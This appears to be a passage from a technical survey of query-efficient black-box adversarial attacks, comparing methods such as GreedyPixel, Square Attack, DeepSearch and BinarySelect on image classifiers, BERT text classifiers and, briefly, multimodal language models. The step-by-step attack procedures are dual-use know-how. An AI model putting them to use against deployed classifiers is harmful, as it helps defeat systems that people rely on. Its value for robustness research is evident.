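| Dataset and l-infinity limit | GuidedRay, 1,000 queries | Best earlier method | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 31.3% | 14.1% | 81.0% | 69.5% |
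| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | 5.3% | 1.8% | 30.4% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | 24.6% | 18.3% | 40.2% | 35.5% |

Finding a working direction seems to be the main obstacle on ImageNet. With one picture of the target class, GuidedRay found such a direction for only 42.0% of images within 10,000 queries, barely more than the 40.2% on which the whole attack succeeded within 5,000. With 30 pictures, success within 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%. The later flipping also matters. When Yuan and colleagues replaced its systematic order with random blocks, success on CIFAR-10 at 5,000 queries fell to 69.5%, level with the best earlier method.

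Yuan and colleagues report two figures that are hard to reconcile. On ImageNet, the single-query test accepts 47.2% of directions taken from target-class pictures. But when they checked such directions at 200 distances each, only 10.1% reached the target class, even though a check at 200 distances should catch nearly everything that one query does.

Targeted label-only search is therefore still difficult. The ImageNet limit of 0.2 is four times the one Ilyas and colleagues used in 2018, although their search took far more queries. The untargeted version of GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of ImageNet images within 5,000 queries at a limit of 0.03, compared with 93.4% for the older method RayS. On CIFAR-10 models trained to resist adversarial examples, the targeted attack succeeded on 5.7% of images, and no earlier method in the comparison exceeded 1.3%.

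### When one query returns thousands of labels

Label-only access is less restrictive when the model labels every pixel. A segmentation model marks each pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, so each query returns a map of labels. The search can use the number of wrong labels as its score, even without probabilities.

*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard score misleads the search because it counts every pixel whose label has changed since the previous round. Suppose a mutation makes 5 more pixels wrong, returns 8 wrong pixels to their original label, and switches 4 others from one wrong label to another. The standard score counts all 17 changes as successes, although there are now 3 fewer wrong pixels. *SegPAR* instead compares each label with the model's original prediction, adding one for each newly wrong pixel and subtracting one for each pixel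 that reverts, so this mutation scores −3.

SegPAR combines this score with a small network that learns during the attack which pixels to change. It searches the region of each predicted class separately so that it doesn't use all its queries on one easy region. Song and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image, aimed to change about 5% of the pixels, and tested 100 images from each of three datasets. They measured the damage by mean intersection over union (MIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged.

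On the VOC2012 dataset, SegPAR cut DeepLabV3's MIoU from 0.861 to 0.238, changing 2.24% of the pixels and using 680 queries on average. RFPAR, the method it builds on, cut the MIoU to 0.466, changing 3.92% of the pixels and using 986 queries. SETR, a transformer model, was less affected. On the street scenes of Cityscapes, SegPAR cut its MIoU from 0.780 to 0.481, while RFPAR cut it to 0.527.

Song and colleagues also tested the new score separately by adding it to older methods. It clearly helped on VOC2012, where it lowered DeepLabV3's MIoU under attack by the random-search method Sparse-RS from 0.423 to 0.258. On the larger Cityscapes images it made RFPAR's result worse, raising the MIoU from 0.176 to 0.210, although RFPAR also changed fewer pixels. Their explanation is that the new score rewards only a net gain in wrong pixels, and so few changes to a large image produce such a gain that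 the search stalls.

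## Choosing positions one at a time: random order, measured importance and borrowed rankings

Once a score can rank mutated inputs, the searcher has to decide where to make each change. The simplest rules pick one position at a time. They differ in how much the searcher knows about a position before changing it, and in how many queries it takes to learn this.

| Rule | Queries spent on choosing | Basis for the choice |
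|---|---|---|
| Random, with repeats | None | None |
| Random, without repeats | None | A list of positions already tried |
| Test every position, then rank | At least one per position: 1,024 for the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, 50,176 for an ImageNet image | The effect of each change on the seed |
| Sample in proportion to past success | None | Changes the search has already made |
| Borrow a ranking | None | A surrogate model's gradient |

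### Random positions

If the searcher draws positions at random and allows repeats, visiting all n positions takes n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) draws on average. For the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 7,700 draws, compared with 1,024 for a shuffled list. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this calculation to argue for a fixed order.

The saving is much smaller in a short search. Guo and colleagues needed an average of 322 queries on a CIFAR-10 model, and 322 random draws from 3,072 colour values would include only about 16 repeats. A repeat can also be useful, because a change that failed earlier may work once other positions have changed.

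Query-only search over single pixels goes back to *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016). Its first method draws a random pixel, with repeats allowed, and sets the pixel's colour values to a fixed size p while keeping their signs, which can be negative because the images are normalised. It then checks the model's label, the only output it needs, and restores the pixel before the next draw. This estimates the share of pixels that are "critical", meaning that changing one of them alone causes an error.

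On CIFAR-10, with p set to 100, nearly 80% of the pixels drawn were critical on average. A single pixel matters less in a large image, so on ImageNet Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan drew sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, and allowed 5,000 attempts.

Some of the new pixel values in these results lie outside the valid range for an image, a serious flaw that the paper acknowledges. An ordinary image file can't store such values, so an attacker who can only upload pictures couldn't use them.

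### A local search around the last changes

Their second method keeps the final image within the valid range and chooses pixels more carefully. It starts with a random 10% of the pixels as candidates, and each round goes as follows:

1. Test each candidate separately. Write an exaggerated value there, query the model, note the probability of the correct class, and restore the pixel.
2. Select the five pixels whose tests lowered that probability the most.
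3. Multiply the colour values of those five pixels by 1.5 and keep the result. A value that would leave the valid range wraps round to the other end. If the range is −2 to 2, for example, 1.6 becomes 2.4 and then −1.6.
4. Query the new image, and stop if the model gets it wrong.
5. Take as the next candidates all the pixels in a small square around each of the five, with sides of about 10 pixels.

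After changing a pixel, the search does not change it again for 30 rounds. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan count at most 500 candidates tested in each round after the first. With their limit of 150 rounds, a search on an ImageNet picture could take nearly 80,000 queries. They report running times but not the number of queries used.

The search never checks whether the five changes together improved the score, although they call it greedy. It also ranks pixels by the effect of one change and then makes a different one. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.4 might do well in a test that sets it to 5, but the search then sets it to 0.6. The test values can still fall outside the valid range, so the original flaw remains in the queries even though the final image is valid. The published sort order also needs to be reversed. The stated aim is to find the pixels that most lower the probability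 of the correct class, but both the description and the pseudocode rank candidates from the highest remaining probability to the lowest, which would select the least useful pixels.

On four ImageNet networks, the search changed an average of 0.40% to 0.55% of the pixels (roughly 200 to 280 pixels). The networks had misclassified 46% to 59% of the original images, and the search raised their error rates to between 72% and 94%. It succeeded on 48% to 85% of the images they had originally classified correctly.

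Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also compared the chosen pixels with those a white-box search would pick using the gradient. About 23% of the chosen pixels were in the top 10% by gradient, more than twice the share expected by chance.

### Testing the whole image first

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) presents CornerSearch, a method that tests every pixel before combining any changes. At each pixel, it tries the eight colours made by setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1. This takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for an ImageNet image. CornerSearch then ranks all these changes by how far they move the scores towards an error, with one list for each wrong class and one for errors of any kind.

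Next, CornerSearch draws changes at random from the top 100 of each list and applies them together. The draw favours higher-ranked changes, so the best has a 1.99% chance of being picked each time and the hundredth has a 0.01% chance. CornerSearch tries 1,000 combinations of two changes from each list, then 1,000 of three, and so on until the model makes an error. With the ten lists for CIFAR-10, each combination size takes up to 10,000 queries.

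CornerSearch changed an average of 2.75 pixels on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.4 for the local search. The comparison is rough, because Croce and Hein took the local search figure from the original paper and had to retrain a network of the same design, but the gap is large enough to suggest that thorough testing greatly reduces the number of changes.

Ranking the pixels first does not reduce the number of queries. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) compared CornerSearch with a search that uses no ranking. The unranked search changes 50 random pixels at once, then randomly swaps some of them for others, keeping each swap that improves the score. The table shows the share of ImageNet images that each network got wrong when the attack changed at most 50 pixels.

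| Method | Query limit | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | 10,000 | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| CornerSearch | 600,000 | 82.0% | 72.0% |

Croce and colleagues call the two only partially comparable. They tested CornerSearch on 100 images instead of 500 because it was slow, and it is designed to change few pixels, not to save queries. Besides using a ranking, CornerSearch also differs from the random search in never building on a combination that nearly works, which the random search does with every swap it keeps. The result is therefore better evidence against ranking once and then guessing than against ranking in general.

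The same kind of test works on other inputs, such as text, where one can delete each word in turn. Testing positions in groups can reduce the number of queries.

### Learning from earlier changes

A search can also favour parts of the image where it has already made large changes. Chen and colleagues do this in their gradient-estimation attack, ZOO, and call it importance sampling. They divide the image into an 8-by-8 grid of regions and find the largest change in each region, separately for each colour. The probability of drawing a position is proportional to the largest change in its region. If an image had four regions of equal size, with largest changes of 0.10, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, half of the draws would come from the first region and 5% from the last.

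Importance sampling takes no extra queries, because the search already records its changes. But the size of a change is only a rough guide to how much it improved the score. The rule can also reinforce itself. A region with no changes has zero probability of being chosen, so the search would never test whether changing it helps.

Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with a perturbation on a coarse 32 by 32 grid and choosing positions with equal probability. They use importance sampling only when they move to grids of 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128, which have many more positions to choose from.

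Their evidence for the rule comes from a single difficult image, a bagel that the attack had to get classified as a "grand piano". The attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds with importance sampling and 17,403 without it. Each round tests 128 positions with two queries each, so the attack used about 3.9 million queries with importance sampling and 4.5 million without it. That is about 12% fewer queries, but the difference could easily be luck because the test used one image and random draws.

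### GreedyPixel and the borrowed ranking

GreedyPixel orders pixels using a surrogate model's gradient. For each pixel, Wang and colleagues add up the absolute slopes of the surrogate's margin with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values. For example, slopes of 0.5, −2 and 1 give 3.5. If each colour value can move by at most ε, changing this pixel should lower the surrogate's margin by about 3.5ε. Sorting the pixels by this sum produces a "priority map".

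GreedyPixel then works down the list. At each pixel, it tests on the target all eight ways of raising or lowering the three colour values by ε, and keeps the best one if it lowers the target's margin. In the example, following the surrogate's slopes would mean lowering red, raising green and lowering blue, but the attack tests the other seven combinations too. Because it keeps only changes that lower the margin, a misleading surrogate can waste queries but can't make the score worse.

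One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries. That is exactly what CornerSearch uses for its ranking, but GreedyPixel keeps useful changes along the way and stops at the first error. Wang and colleagues tested it with an l-infinity limit of 4/255, or about 0.016, and at most 20,000 queries:

| Target model | Dataset | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1,997 |
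| VGG19 | ImageNet | 84.7% | 6,662 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| ViT-Base | ImageNet | 37.8% | 16,096 |

Success rates are lower on ImageNet mainly because the images are larger. At eight queries per pixel, an attack limited to 20,000 queries can reach only 2,500 pixels, about 5% of the image. Success on ResNet-50 rose to 98.1% with a limit of 100,000 queries and to 99.9% with 400,000.

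Wang and colleagues call the attack sparse, which is true only compared with methods that change nearly every pixel. It averaged 1,997 queries on CIFAR-10, so it visited about 250 pixels, or 24% of the image, although it may have left some of them unchanged. Without the l-infinity limit, it averaged 318 queries and so visited about 40 pixels. BruSLe, an attack designed to change few pixels, succeeded on 98.7% of the images with only 10 pixels.

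The comparisons in the GreedyPixel paper do not establish its claim that GreedyPixel is the strongest black-box attack to date. MCG, an attack that trains a generator in advance, succeeded on 99.5% of the CIFAR-10 images with an average of 745 queries. The paper's black-box comparisons also leave out Square Attack.

### How much the order helps

Wang and colleagues ran the same attack with three kinds of ordering to measure how much the priority map helps. The attack always succeeded on CIFAR-10, so the table gives the average number of queries for that dataset. For ImageNet, it gives the success rate on ResNet-50 within 20,000 queries.

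| Source of the order | CIFAR-10, average queries | ImageNet, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's own gradient | 1,510 | 86.1% |
| Best surrogate | 1,997 | 60.0% |
| Random | 2,220 | 54.9% |

A good ranking helps, but most of the benefit is lost when the ranking comes from another model. On CIFAR-10, the best surrogate saved 223 queries compared with random order, while the target's own gradient saved 710. On ImageNet, the best surrogate raised the success rate by 5.1 percentage points out of a possible 31.2.

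A different surrogate might do better. All the surrogates in the experiment were trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training), whereas the targets were trained in the ordinary way. Wang and colleagues say that adversarially trained surrogates give better results than ordinary ones, but they did not test this, because they used random orders as a stand-in for ordinary surrogates.

Borrowing only the order of positions is still much safer than borrowing the whole perturbation. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, used four gradient-based methods to build sparse perturbations on one network, then tried them on five others without further search. The best average success rate was 20.27%.

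Even the target's own gradient can rank positions poorly when the changes are large. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) points out that moving a pixel to an extreme colour is a large step, so its effect also depends on the model's curvature.

### When the ranking goes out of date

A ranking made on the seed becomes outdated as the search changes the input. In the earlier eight-position example with an interaction, lowering position 1 cuts the gain from raising position 2 from 0.6 to 0.2. Position 3, whose gain is still 0.4, should then come first.

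The searcher could measure all the remaining positions again after each change. In this example, finding an error that way would take up to 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 26 queries, compared with 10 using the old ranking, and both methods would make the same four changes.

Real images require many more queries. Repeating CornerSearch's tests would take about 8,000 queries for every new ranking of a CIFAR-10 image. Croce and Hein reject this as "overly expensive", and add that a poor early choice would still harm the rest of the search. The local search by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan is a compromise. It makes a new ranking in every round but includes only pixels near the last changes, so it can miss a better pixel elsewhere.

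Computing a new ranking with a surrogate takes no queries. Wang and colleagues tried re-ranking the positions at regular intervals and starting again from the top of the new list. They also tried returning to the top of the original list at about the same intervals. The table shows the success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Pixels visited before restarting | Surrogate, old list | Surrogate, new list | Target's gradient, old list | Target's gradient, new list |
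|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 29.9% | 40.0% | 50.3% | 97.4% |
| About 300 | 86.1% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| About 500 | 97.6% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 100% |

Without restarts, the attack succeeded on every image with either source of gradients. It did worse when it restarted with a new ranking. The restarts seem to be the cause, because at every interval a new ranking gave better results than the old one. Each restart sends the search back to pixels near the top of the ranking, so many others are never tried.

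Making a new ranking every 100 pixels helped most with the target's own gradient, raising the success rate from 50.3% to 97.4%. A ranking can therefore go badly out of date after changes to only a tenth of the image. New rankings from the surrogate helped much less, probably because they show how the changes have affected the surrogate, not the target. Wang and colleagues do not report testing the obvious alternative of re-ranking only the unvisited pixels.

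Interactions between pixel changes also undermine GreedyPixel's stated guarantee that, after one full pass, no change to a single pixel can lower the margin further. The guarantee would hold if the effects of separate changes added up, but a later change can make an earlier choice wrong.

Suppose the interaction term in the eight-position example is −18·d₁·d₂ instead of −10·d₁·d₂. A search that visits position 2 first will raise it, which lowers the margin by 0.6. It will then lower position 1, which lowers the margin by another 0.08. Switching position 2 from up to down would now lower the margin by another 0.24, but the search has already passed that position. The guarantee holds only after a full pass in which the search changes nothing.

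## Choosing positions in groups: blocks, squares and repeated halving

Testing every position of an ImageNet picture separately takes tens of thousands of queries. If the searcher instead moves groups of positions, each in a single direction, testing the whole picture takes only one query per group. But each query measures only the group's combined effect, and the effects of individual positions can cancel out.

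In the eight-position linear example, raising position 1 adds 0.8 to the margin and raising position 2 subtracts 0.6. Raising both adds only 0.2, so a searcher who tests them as a pair would mistake the two strongest positions for a weak group. If the searcher pairs all the neighbours this way (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on), moving each pair in its best direction lowers the margin by 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.06, which leaves it at 1.04. No combination of these pairs produces an error, although moving the positions separately could lower the margin to −0.76.

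Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 works much better because the weights in each pair have the same sign. Lowering the first pair brings the margin to 0.3, and raising the second brings it to −0.5. A searcher that tries raising each pair before lowering it needs three queries, compared with ten for the original search.

The searcher can't see the weights, so they need some other reason to expect the members of a group to push the same way. In images, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects, so the searcher can group those. They can also repair a bad grouping by splitting it. After the first set of pairs has brought the margin to 1.04, the searcher tries the positions one at a time. Moving position 1 back up raises the margin, but moving position 2 from down to up brings it to −0.16. The whole search takes ten queries, so the bad pairs did no harm in this case.

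### A grid that gets finer

Moon and colleagues use such splitting in their Parsimonious attack, which moves every colour value up or down by the full l-infinity limit, ε. The best perturbation for a linear model always has this form, because each position should move as far as the limit allows. Moon and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps, on a CIFAR-10 network until it converged. Although the network is not linear, most of the changes PGD made were also at +ε or −ε.

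The search therefore only has to decide which values to raise. It begins with every value lowered and a coarse grid, with blocks of 32 by 32 pixels on ImageNet and 4 by 4 on CIFAR-10. Each colour has its own blocks, which makes 192 groups on either dataset. The search then goes as follows:

1. Measure how much raising each block would improve the score.
2. Raise the blocks with the largest gains, as long as raising them helps.
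3. Lower any raised block again if that now helps.
4. Split each block into four smaller ones that keep its direction, and repeat.

The attack handles 64 blocks at a time, so it can keep useful changes before it has measured the whole image.

The attack keeps the old gains in a sorted list and, after each change, measures only the top block again. If that block's new gain is still larger than the next block's recorded gain, the attack raises the block. Otherwise, it puts the block back into the list with its new gain. In the eight-position example with the interaction term −10·d₁·d₂, this method finds an error in 12 queries, while measuring everything again took up to 26. After the attack lowers position 1, it needs only one new measurement to find that position 2 now has a smaller gain than position 3.

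This shortcut is safe if gains can only shrink as the search goes on, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues show with a two-position example that the property can fail. Raising the second position adds 0.57 to the cross-entropy loss while the first is down, but 1.43 once the first is up. The gains differ only because the score is the cross-entropy loss. The model in the example is linear, so they would be equal if the score were its raw output.

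They also prove a guarantee for functions that are nearly submodular, but it includes a penalty that can grow with the square of the number of positions. An image has so many positions that the guarantee is probably useless. In experiments on 100 CIFAR-10 images, however, greedily raising blocks reached about the same loss as PGD, and a version that also lowered some of them again did slightly better.

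On the Inception-v3 network, with ε at 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, the Parsimonious attack succeeded on 98.5% of images and averaged 722 queries. Bandits, a gradient-estimation method that also exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels, succeeded on 94.9% and averaged 1,030. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the Parsimonious attack succeeded on 48.0% of images, against 38.6% for Bandits and 47.2% for PGD. PGD ran for only 20 steps, while the Parsimonious attack could make 20,000 queries, which makes the result against PGD less impressive.

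### DeepSearch: treating the network as linear, repeatedly

*DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) starts from a theorem about linear models. If the searcher compares the scores at each position's two extremes, leaving the other positions unchanged, then combining the lower-scoring extremes gives the lowest score anywhere within the l-infinity limit. One test per position is therefore enough on a linear model. In the eight-position example, the searcher raises positions 2, 4 and 6, lowers the rest, and reaches −0.76.

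On a network, DeepSearch makes the same measurements, changes all the positions at once, and measures again from the new image if the model still classifies it correctly. With n positions, the first pass takes up to 2n queries. Later passes take n, because each position is already at one of its extremes. Unlike the basic loop, DeepSearch moves to the new image without checking that its score is better. With more than two classes, each pass lowers the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. This takes no extra queries, since every query returns the scores of all classes.

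For images, Zhang and colleagues used the coarse grid and starting block sizes of the Parsimonious attack. They compared their attack with Parsimonious under an l-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Network | DeepSearch, success | Average queries | Parsimonious, success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 100% | 229 | 100% | 337 |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 83.1% | 1,808 | 78.9% | 2,174 |
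| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 247 | 100% | 339 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 47.7% | 963 | 47.4% | 1,228 |
| ImageNet | 99.3% | 561 | 98.3% | 660 |

DeepSearch's median was 196 queries on four of the five networks, which is about how many it takes to make one pass over the 192 starting blocks plus a few checks. So at least half of the successful attacks on those networks seem to have needed only the coarsest grid.

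Starting with single colour values instead of blocks raised the average from 247 to 462 queries on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and from 963 to 2,292 on the adversarially trained one. Starting with blocks larger than 4 by 4 made little difference. Even with blocks of 16 by 16, each a quarter of the image, attacking the ordinary network took only 259 queries. Splitting seems to correct a starting grid that is too coarse, but it can't correct one that is too fine.

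After finding an error, DeepSearch tries to shrink the perturbation by scaling all the changes down together, using a binary search to find the smallest size at which the error persists. It then reruns the whole attack within that smaller limit, and repeats until it finds no new error. In the eight-position example, the margin is 1.5 − 11.3d when every position moves by d in its best direction. The binary search therefore reduces d from 0.2 to about 0.133, and on a linear model no further improvement is possible.

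With refinement, DeepSearch's average l-infinity distance on CIFAR-10 was 1.64% of the image's largest value, about half the Parsimonious attack's 3.36%. But the Parsimonious attack stops at the first misclassified input it finds, and the query counts in the table leave out the queries DeepSearch uses for refinement. The same step could reduce the distance for almost any l-infinity attack.

### Square Attack: groups without a grid

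A fixed grid limits the search, because a sensitive part of the image may lie across the border between two blocks. Andriushchenko and colleagues drop the grid and draw a new square in every round. The l-infinity version of Square Attack works like this:

1. Cover the seed with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour, raise or lower all the values by ε at random.
2. Take the current side length from a fixed schedule.
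3. Place a square of that size at random, anywhere that it fits inside the image.
4. For each of the three colours, choose up or down at random, and add or subtract 2ε throughout the square.
5. Clip every value to within ε of the seed and to the valid range.
6. Query the result, keep or discard it as in the basic loop, and continue from step 2 until the model makes an error.

The step of 2ε, twice the limit, works because nearly every value is already at its upper or lower extreme. Adding 2ε moves a lowered value to its upper extreme, and clipping keeps a raised value where it is. Each new square therefore replaces the earlier changes in its area and can correct mistakes there. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA can't do this because it never reuses a direction.

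The first squares cover 5% of the image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On an image 224 pixels wide, the side length starts at 50 pixels and falls to 35, 25, 18 and eventually 3. Like the finer grids, the smaller squares allow detailed corrections once large changes stop helping.

With ε at 0.05, the attack gave these results on 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

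| Network | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 means that the random stripes alone caused an error in at least half the pictures. The results are also stable across random draws. Ten runs on ResNet-50 averaged 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2.

More elaborate ways to place squares have not clearly done better than Square Attack. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) adjusts the sizes and positions of a set of squares, using ten candidate solutions at a time. Its attack averaged 226.8 queries and failed on 1.2% of images, while Square Attack averaged 197 queries and failed on 0.3%.

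### Why squares suit convolutional filters

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over the image. A 3-by-3 filter multiplies the nine values under it by nine weights and adds the results. To change this sum as much as possible, the searcher has to change all nine values. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore look for the shape that fully covers the filter in the most places, and prove that it is a square, or as near to one as the number of pixels allows. With 36 pixels, a 6-by-6 square covers the filter in 16 places, a 4-by-9 rectangle in 14, a 3-by-12 rectangle in 10, and a 2-by-18 rectangle in none.

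This argument concerns the largest possible change, which also requires each value to move in the direction that suits its weight. If a filter's weights add up to zero, as in a simple edge detector, raising all the values under it by the same amount has no effect, so the filter responds only along the edges of the square. The argument therefore explains the shape but not why every value in the square should move in the same direction.

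Andriushchenko and colleagues base the direction of the change on the observation that gradients are often roughly constant over small areas. Suppose every pixel in a 10-by-10 square has the same effect on the margin. Moving them all in the same direction has 100 times the effect of moving one, whereas moving each up or down at random typically has only about 10 times the effect, because most of the changes cancel.

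A checkerboard shows when moving everything together fails. If raising the "black" pixels lowers the margin and raising the "white" ones increases it by the same amount, a 2-by-2 square that moves as one has no effect at all. Andriushchenko and colleagues use a pattern of this kind to explain why their convergence proof does not cover the attack they recommend. (Their formula for it, with signs (−1)^(kl) at row k and column l, does not actually cancel, but (−1)^(k+l) does.)

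They also tested each design choice on ResNet-50. In the table, "scattered" means the same number of pixels as in a square, chosen at random across the image. Every version succeeded on all the images.

| Shape | Directions drawn | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
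| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for everything | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random values | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The fall from 401 to 73 queries combines two changes, replacing scattered pixels with squares and using one direction per colour instead of one per value. Squares cut the average from 401 to 153 when each value has its own direction, and from 339 to 73 when each colour has one. Using one direction per colour helps scattered pixels only a little, but it halves the number of queries for squares. This fits the argument about gradients, since there is no particular reason to expect distant pixels to need changes in the same direction.

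The evidence for squares over rectangles is weaker. The experimenters drew each rectangle's two sides at random so that its area matched the square's on average. But about 72% of rectangles drawn this way are smaller than the square, and a few are much larger. The rise from 73 to 93 queries could therefore come from the variation in size rather than the shape.

Square Attack also works on networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip over pixels. It averaged 48 to 86 queries on three such networks, so its success doesn't depend on a particular filter layout.

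### Transformers

Many image models are now transformers, which have no small sliding filters. A common one, ViT-B/16, cuts the picture into 16-by-16-pixel patches and computes weighted sums over each patch. A square narrower than 16 pixels can't cover a whole patch. With the default schedule, the squares become that narrow after 1,000 queries, by which time the attack has usually succeeded. If the attack depends on covering whole patches, squares should still work on ViT-B/16, at least early in the search.

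Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) provide a test in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, using 1,000 pictures and a perturbation limit of 0.05. During the search, their own attack, RIBA, trains a small network on the queries made so far to predict the score of any perturbation, and uses these predictions to decide what to try next. On ImageNet, RIBA also changes pixels in groups, because it computes a 32 by 32 perturbation and enlarges it to fit the picture.

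| Attack | Inception-v3, average | Inception-v3, median | ViT-B/16, average | ViT-B/16, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 221 | 31 | 204 | 102 |
| RIBA | 239 | 66 | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack succeeded on 99.9% of images against the transformer. Its median number of queries was three times as high as on Inception-v3, but its average was slightly lower. Krone and colleagues conclude that the striped start does not suit transformers. This is plausible because a good start mainly helps with easy images, which determine the median. The similar average suggests that the squares themselves still work. But the experiment compares only two networks and omits the direct test, which would be to run Square Attack with a different start on the transformer. It also omits scattered pixels, so it does not show how much the square shape contributes on the transformer.

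RIBA, which did not group positions in this test, averaged 107 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 147 for Square Attack. Grouping is therefore not the only way to save queries on small images. However, Krone and colleagues had tuned RIBA on that same network, while they ran Square Attack with its recommended settings.

Squares are also used to attack language models that accept images. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) keeps the random-square step but replaces the confidence score with a binary comparison between two inputs.

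### Letting the search set the size

Researchers have had to design the schedule for the size of the squares by hand. On CIFAR-10, one recommended schedule starts with squares that cover 30% of the image and another with 80%. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to choose the side length based on how many queries the search has used and how often its recent changes have helped. If few changes have helped lately, the network can switch to smaller squares. A second network chooses the colours.

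Yatsura and colleagues trained both on a single CIFAR-10 model to which they had full access, then used them without further training to attack models they could only query. They report that the learned version lowered robust accuracy, the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack, by up to 5.6% more than the hand-made schedules on CIFAR-10, and by up to 20% more on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These are the largest gains, but the transfer to other models and datasets suggests that the success rate of recent changes is a useful guide to group size.

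### Repeated halving on text

Grouping can also help find the single most important position. Many attacks on text classifiers first delete each word in turn to see which deletion lowers the probability of the correct class the most. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, instead delete each half of the text in turn. They keep splitting the half whose deletion lowered the probability more until one word remains. Each split takes two queries, so a text of n words takes about 2·log₂(n) queries, or 16 instead of 256 for a 256-word text.

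To find the next word, BinarySelect stores the results of earlier splits and continues from the most promising part that it has not fully explored. On 1,000 IMDB film reviews, it needed an average of 17.2 queries to find the first word and 57.0 to find the first ten, compared with 230.6 for deleting each word in turn. On AG News, where articles average only about 40 words, finding ten words took 35.9 queries, compared with 39.5 for deleting each word in turn. Ranking all n words in a text with BinarySelect would take nearly 2n queries, about twice as many as testing them one by one.

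Opposite effects can cancel in halving, just as they can with pairs of pixels. Suppose deleting "superb" from a positive review would lower the probability of "positive" by 0.30, while deleting "dull" would raise it by 0.25. Both words are in the first half. The second half contains "pleasant", whose deletion would lower the probability by 0.10. If the effects are additive, deleting the first half lowers the probability by only 0.05, so the search continues in the second half and picks "pleasant" rather than "superb".

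Such mistakes appear to be common. The word that mattered most when deleted on its own was missing from BinarySelect's top ten in 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews and 255 of 1,000 AG News articles. Halving is still much better than guessing, since ten random words missed it in 921 reviews and 647 articles.

Ghosh and Rusert then used both methods in an attack that replaces up to 15 words with synonyms. The table shows their results for the BERT classifier, with success rates calculated from its accuracy before and after the attack. The last column is the number of queries per text divided by the success rate.

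| Texts (average length) | Method | Success rate | Queries per text | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (215 words) | One by one | 44.4% | 317 | 713 |
| IMDB | Halving | 28.5% | 173 | 607 |
| Yelp (157 words) | One by one | 52.6% | 222 | 422 |
| Yelp | Halving | 47.1% | 150 | 318 |
| AG News (43 words) | One by one | 37.1% | 125 | 336 |
| AG News | Halving | 35.3% | 127 | 359 |

On IMDB, halving cuts the queries per text by 45%, but the attack also fails more often, so the queries per success fall by only 15%. On the short news articles, halving is slightly worse by every measure. It did best in an attack that could change at most five single characters, where it cut the average number of queries from 108 to 31, though the success rate fell from 44% to 35%.

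Repeated halving takes fewer queries than testing every word when a few changes are enough. But with no limit on the number of replacements, it took 526 queries per IMDB review against the DistilBERT classifier, compared with 407 for testing every word. Ghosh and Rusert calculated that choosing the better method for each review could reduce the number of queries to 341, but that requires knowing in advance how many words the attack will have to change. They tried to guess the number of changes from the classifier's initial confidence, and the best version took 419 queries, slightly more than testing every word in every review.

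## Choosing the new value: random values, extremes, fixed directions and shapes

After picking a position, the searcher has to choose its new value. The simplest options are a random value within the limit, a small step up or down, and the largest change the limit allows. We can compare them using a linear model, a limit of 0.2, and a position whose weight is equally likely to be 4 or −4. The searcher keeps a change only if the margin falls, and tries each step upwards before downwards.

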